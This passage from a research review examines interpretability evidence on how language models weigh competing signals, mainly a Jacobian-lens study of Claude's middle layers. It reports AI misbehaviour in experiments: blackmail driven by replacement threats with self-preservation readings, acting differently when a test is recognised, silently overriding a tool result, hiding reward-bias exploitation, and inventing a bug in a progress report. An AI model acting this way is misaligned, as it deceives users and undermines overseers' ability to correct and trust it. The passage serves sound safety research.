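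These invented numbers come close to Gemma's results, although the steering barely changes any single step. A probe couldn't predict the outcome early because nothing would have settled it yet. Later, a probe could detect from the scratchpad whether the model had dropped the plan. Steering along the probe's direction might still do little, because later layers could read the plan from the earlier tokens. But a probe should then score well above 0.74 at the end, so the account holds only if the probe reads the text poorly or the model can still change course when it acts.

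If choices do form this way, a monitor that measures desperation could estimate the risk of blackmail but not predict which runs will end in it. If desperation is a general influence, it should also affect unrelated choices. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which models sabotage code or assist fraud. Steering towards calm in those scenarios would show whether the direction's effect is broad or specific to blackmail.

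The pressures may also meet in the desperate coordinate itself. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* varied two of them separately, with 100 runs per condition. Gemma blackmailed in 28 runs with both replacement and a conflict between its goals and the company's, in 1 run with only replacement, and in none with only the goal conflict or neither pressure. Simple addition could produce this pattern, even though it looks as if the network has to combine the two pressures. Suppose the log-odds of blackmail (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of restraint) start at −8.2 and each pressure adds 3.6. The probability of blackmail is then about 0.03% with neither pressure, 1% with either one and 27% with both.

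The same four conditions would also work for the third and fifth tests. If adding either pressure moves the desperate coordinate, the coordinate might combine them. If only the threat of replacement moves it, it is more likely one of the competing signals. Researchers could then keep the threat in the prompt but hold the coordinate at its value from runs without the threat. If Gemma still blackmails about as often, the threat must be affecting the choice by some other route.

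## A shared set of representations in the middle layers

Each candidate stage so far applies to only one kind of conflict. For example, the attention score that disturbs multiple-choice answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku has no known link to the choice between blackmail and restraint. A general stage would need a common format that can represent many kinds of consideration and that many later components can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic report evidence of such a format in the middle layers of the company's Claude models. They compare it to a structure that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain.

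### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory tries to explain why people are aware of only some of what their brains process. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that, on this theory, the brain has many specialised processors, for vision, language or movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A workspace of very limited capacity connects them. Information that enters the workspace reaches all the processors, and the person can report it, reason with it and act on it. Information competes to enter, and entry is abrupt. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness produces either a large, sustained response across the brain or a small one that soon dies away, an effect called ignition. If language models had a workspace of this kind, conflicting signals might compete to enter it. Gurnee and colleagues test only the theory's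 functional claims and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

To find representations that a model could put into words, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to a middle-layer vector would change the final-layer vectors, at the same position and at all later ones. The answer is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of middle-layer and final-layer coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables for 1,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged them over passages and positions, which leaves one matrix J for each layer:

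J = average of (change in final-layer state / change in middle-layer state)

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual output step:

J-lens reading = output step (J × h)

The reading is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts. The averaging matters because any single prompt uses a concept in a particular way. In a question about legs, the concept "spider" raises the score for "8", but across ordinary text it should mostly raise the score for "spider".

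The logit lens skips the multiplication by J, which amounts to assuming that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose a middle-layer state is h = (3, 0), and the output step scores "the" by the first coordinate and "spider" by the second. The logit lens scores "the" at 3 and "spider" at 0. Suppose also that raising the first coordinate by 1 in this layer raises the final state's first coordinate by 0.1 and its second by 0.8, on average. The J-lens then converts (3, 0) into (0.3, 2.4) and ranks "spider" first.

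The two lenses agree in the last layers but differ in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested both on six sets of prompts for which they knew what unspoken concept the model should compute, and in all six the J-lens found it more reliably than the logit lens. They also tried both lenses on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and hide this from users. Only the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies. So when the logit lens finds no answer in a middle layer, as in many of the earlier cases, the J-lens may still find one there.

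Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more words than coordinates, so some mixture of these vectors can usually reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such mixture, and these components never account for more than about 10% of the variation in a layer.

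### Three bands of layers

The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. Up to about layer 38, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Between about 38 and 92, it shows abstract concepts that often persist across tokens. For example, when the model counted to five, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. After layer 92, the lens shows the predicted next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the three bands sensory, workspace and motor.

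It is unclear whether the early layers really lack such concepts, because the average derivative may be unreliable for layers so far from the output. In that case, the lens would miss concepts that are there.

Later components seem to read the J-space especially widely. In the middle band, feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and some attention heads specialise in copying these vectors between positions. To test these heads, the researchers added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while Sonnet 4.5 read a question about whether it detected an implanted thought. The model named the added concept 54% of the time. Removing the 1% of middle-band heads that best copy J-lens vectors reduced this to 9%, while removing random heads from the same layers did not lower it.

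A February 2026 study of introspection fits the same division, since it found that signals about a model's own internal state peak in the late-middle layers and fade before the output. If the last layers mostly prepare the next token, a model could represent something about its own state without that information ever appearing in its output.

### Changing a step in the middle of an answer

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the animal. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates along "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

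Across 50 questions of this type, swapping the middle step for a random alternative from the same category made the matching answer the model's top choice in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked best about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the step to compute the answer, rather than that the swap changes the answer directly because the "spider" vector already contains some "8".

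Another experiment came close to the fifth test for a weighing stage. The researchers built a direction for each unspoken step without using the J-lens, then split it into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component made up 10 to 15% of the direction's variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's influence had passed through the J-space.

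Arithmetic is the clearest example of a network combining several inputs. In Opus 4.5, the J-lens's top reading for "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7" was 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The effect of 63 depended on which intermediate result it replaced, so later layers must perform the remaining operations on it.

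Like the combining network, a large language model can therefore compute a quantity from several inputs in its middle layers and use it afterward. But sums have one right procedure, and a model that learns it has to compute the intermediate values somehow. Nothing similar requires a model to compute an intermediate value when a user contradicts it.

### Tasks that do and do not need the J-space

Not all of the model's processing goes through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read the question about it. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. It also detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish, although "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens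 readings about as often in this task as in the others.

They then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, sparing those for words the model was about to output. The strongest ablation, which covered the most layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero. Scores on analogies, translation and summaries also fell, to well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school-level maths problems held up much better when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because the text then stored the intermediate steps.

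Even the strongest ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions. This is a problem for the idea of a general weighing stage, because much of the evidence on sycophancy and harmful intent comes from multiple-choice questions. If the model can select an option without the J-space, the competition between options may also happen outside it. However, the ablation study used questions without any opposing pressure, and the model may use the J-space when there is pressure. Repeating the study with a user's wrong opinion in the prompt would test this.

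### Holding a concept in mind

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models can keep one thing in mind while doing another, as people can. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of "crookedly", the top J-lens reading was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readings at the same place were "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers. Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared.

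Some of this is priming. For fruits and sums, just mentioning the target put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the target left it there about as often as mentioning it did. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant kept it out more often, so the model has some ability to exclude a concept.

When the model had to handle two concepts at once, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared together at the same token about as often as chance would predict (46% against 53%). But a concept and the answer to a sum appeared together only 9% of the time, against 29% by chance. The answer also reached the top few readings in 72% of replies, compared with 95% when the sum was the only task. So a calculation seems to compete with other contents for space. However, the two tasks don't conflict, and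 the model can work on them at different tokens, which it can't do when it has to choose between two answers.

### One word with two meanings

A different experiment did force the network to settle on one of two signals. The researchers completed a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' input vectors instead of a country's name. They varied the blend from entirely one country to entirely the other and recorded the activations at every layer.

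In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly with the blend. If 60% of the input came from France and 40% from China, the activation would sit roughly 60% of the way from its value for pure China to its value for pure France. From about layer 38, it sat close to one country's value or the other's and switched sharply between them as the blend changed. At the most ambiguous blend, individual sentences fell near one country or the other, with few in between. The J-space component settled sooner than the rest of the activation.

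This counts against a purely additive picture of the middle layers, since adding two contributions would preserve the blend. The network resolves the competition well before its final scores. The main measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the result can't be an artefact of the lens.

But the experiment used one control for both signals, so giving France more weight automatically gave China less. It therefore doesn't show how the network would respond if each signal varied alone, which the third test requires. Recognising which country a token names may also be just sorting inputs into familiar categories, whereas a user's opinion and a stored fact arrive in different places and forms, and both can be clear.

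### An objection that the reply leaves out

To study conflict with a model's preferences, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. Then they began its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readings. It was much weaker when they began the reply with the preferred option, and in the base model, which had no training as an assistant.

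Despite this signal, in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its reply. In the one remaining case, it said that it had no preferences. When the forced opening instead contained a wrong fact or misstated someone else's obvious preference, the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case, even though "BUT" was much weaker. The strength of "BUT" therefore does not predict whether the model will reverse course.

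The reading also comes after the reply has begun, so it can't reflect a stage that led to the choice. It suggests that the model registers a mismatch between its preference and the text already written. Since nobody removed or added the "BUT" signal in this experiment, its effect on the rest of the reply is unknown.

### Naming a country and avoiding it

A better test of competing signals came from an exchange with Dehaene and Naccache, who suggested adapting a method psychologists use to study deliberate control. Each prompt hints at something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model must then name either the country described or a different one. In the second case, the description makes "France" the obvious answer, but the instruction rules it out.

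Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept in 63 such items. Removing it late in the middle band, at layers 75 to 92, made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it earlier, at layers 38 to 54, had almost no effect on naming but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Perturbing another concept of the same kind by the same amount caused far fewer of these errors.

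The network therefore seems to use the early "France" signal to keep the word out of its answer. The signal can't lower the score for "France" in every prompt, because removing it did not make naming easier. Its effect depends on the instruction, much as the effect of the harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on the refuse-and-redirect feature. This is good evidence that one signal changes how the network uses another. It doesn't show that the network compares them, because the experiment did not identify where the instruction and the concept interact or vary the strength of either.

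### Readings from alignment tests

The researchers also applied the J-lens to Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. As the model read about the executive's affair, the readings included "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal". When it reached the announcement of the shutdown, they included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before it replied, they included "leverage", "threatening" and "solution".

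These words match the content of the emails, and a model could register all of them without planning anything. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. The readings also included "fake" and "fictional", so Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for about 30 such words. The model then wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

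This suggests that recognising the test was one of the influences on the model's behaviour. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises a simpler explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. The ablation may just stop the model from writing words such as "test", which would change its later reasoning. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the unaltered runs, including those where it didn't mention a test.

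In another case, a tool returned a wrong result that conflicted with the model's own calculation, and the model replaced it with the correct one without telling the user. The J-lens showed "hiding" as the model called the tool and "secret" after the result arrived. "Hiding" can't be a response to the conflict, because it appeared before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues trace it to a system prompt that described tool calls as private.

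### Training a model to reflect

If models reason with concepts they could put into words, changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They took 10,000 tasks, interrupted each one at a random point and added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. Then they trained the model to answer with a short reflection based on Anthropic's written principles. They did not train it on examples of better behaviour in the tasks themselves.

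In later tests, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one, the model was placed in a session where an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and was then asked for a progress report. In the other, the system prompt gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to mislead, such as by exaggerating a client's legal risk to increase fees, and a user asked an innocent question. Another model graded the replies from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

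Before the model replied, its J-lens readings now contained more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth". The researchers removed the vectors for these words from both the original model and the trained one:

| Test | Model | Dishonesty | Dishonesty with ethical words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented bug | Trained to reflect | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
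| Hidden instruction | Trained to reflect | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the ablation undid most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, so the ethical concepts account for nearly all of the gain. The second result is weaker than it looks because the trained model's score rose by 0.18, but the original model's also rose by 0.10. Much of the trained model's rise may therefore have nothing to do with the training. With the ethical words removed from both models, the trained model was still 0.25 points more honest, which is about three quarters of the original 0.33-point gap.

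The second test does set two considerations against each other, because the system prompt calls for deception while the model's training favors honesty. Strengthening the ethical concepts makes the model more likely to be honest, but this would also happen in an additive network.

### Why a shared format is not yet a comparison

In these experiments, several concepts can be read from the middle layers at once, before the answer is ready for output, and changing one of them can change the answer. These results meet much of the first, second and fourth tests. But none of the experiments shows the network comparing two opposing reasons or identifies a single variable that both reasons affect.

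The J-lens is also poorly suited to finding a stage where the model weighs competing signals. It gives a list of words with no relations between them, and Gurnee and colleagues note that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. A list containing both "leverage" and "ethical" would look the same whether the network was weighing one against the other or each was affecting the reply on its own. The variable in a comparison might also be something like "the user is probably wrong", which no single word on the list could express.

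The tools could still help with the earlier cases. When a user insists that hydrogen is the answer and the model would otherwise say helium, the J-lens could show whether both words are present in the layers between where the model processes the opinion and where it chooses a letter. Researchers could then weaken each word separately and see whether the other strengthens. If it did, the two would be competing inside the J-space and not just in the final scores.

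### Single words, missing loops and uncertain entry

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can show only concepts that fit into a single token, and "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". This limit may explain some failed swaps. In one set of 192 trials, the researchers exchanged concepts such as countries, animals and numbers across 16 kinds of question. Only 76 swaps gave the matching answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between numbers never worked at normal strength. An extension of the method that covers longer words handled concepts such as "photosynthesis" better, but it sometimes showed the answer instead of the concept leading to it.

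The comparison with the brain also has gaps. Loops between brain regions keep information in the workspace active, whereas a transformer has no loops within a single pass. The sequence of layers may partly make up for this, and the model can also read back what it has written. Gurnee and colleagues have not worked out what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They found some competition for entry but don't know whether it resembles ignition.

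Dehaene and Naccache originally objected that the paper had not demonstrated all-or-none entry. They proposed testing the model with stimuli of graded strength, and the final version includes the blended-countries experiment. They also thought 25 active concepts seemed too many for a workspace, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Later analyses suggested that many of the 25 are facets of the same idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across the whole middle band, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache find the parallels with the brain striking but advise caution, partly because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations.

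In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The first is that some representations are available for reasoning and report, and the researchers consider the evidence for this strong. The second is that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The third is that this stream has the structure of a global workspace, including separate modules that it connects. The researchers are not yet convinced of the second claim, and a general weighing stage would need something close to it. If arithmetic and ethical judgement each use their own part of the J-space through their own mechanisms, an arithmetic consideration and an ethical one could both be present without interacting.

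Nanda and two collaborators tried the methods on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the main pattern, including some control over what the model holds in mind, but swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported. The bands of layers were less distinct than in Claude. The experiments on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes or a weaker model. For two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so those results don't show that Qwen used the middle step. The best evidence for a shared format therefore still comes from closed models that only Anthropic can examine in this way.

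### What such tools can be trusted to do

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for finding transcripts that deserve a closer look. They don't claim it would reveal every harmful plan, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does. Nanda similarly expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

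Other tools describe an activation in full sentences, which can express relations between concepts that a list of words can't. But they require much more computation, and their descriptions may include things that are not in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues compared one such tool with the J-lens by having an automated auditor use each to judge 18 claims about a model's internal states across six transcripts. The auditor did about as well with the J-lens as with the other tool on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. In one of those two, the model had answered an English message in Russian. The sentence-writing tool had indicated that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, but the J-lens showed no specifically Russian words there. The researchers based the correct answers on the sentence-writing tool's results, so the comparison measures the tools'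 agreement more than their accuracy.
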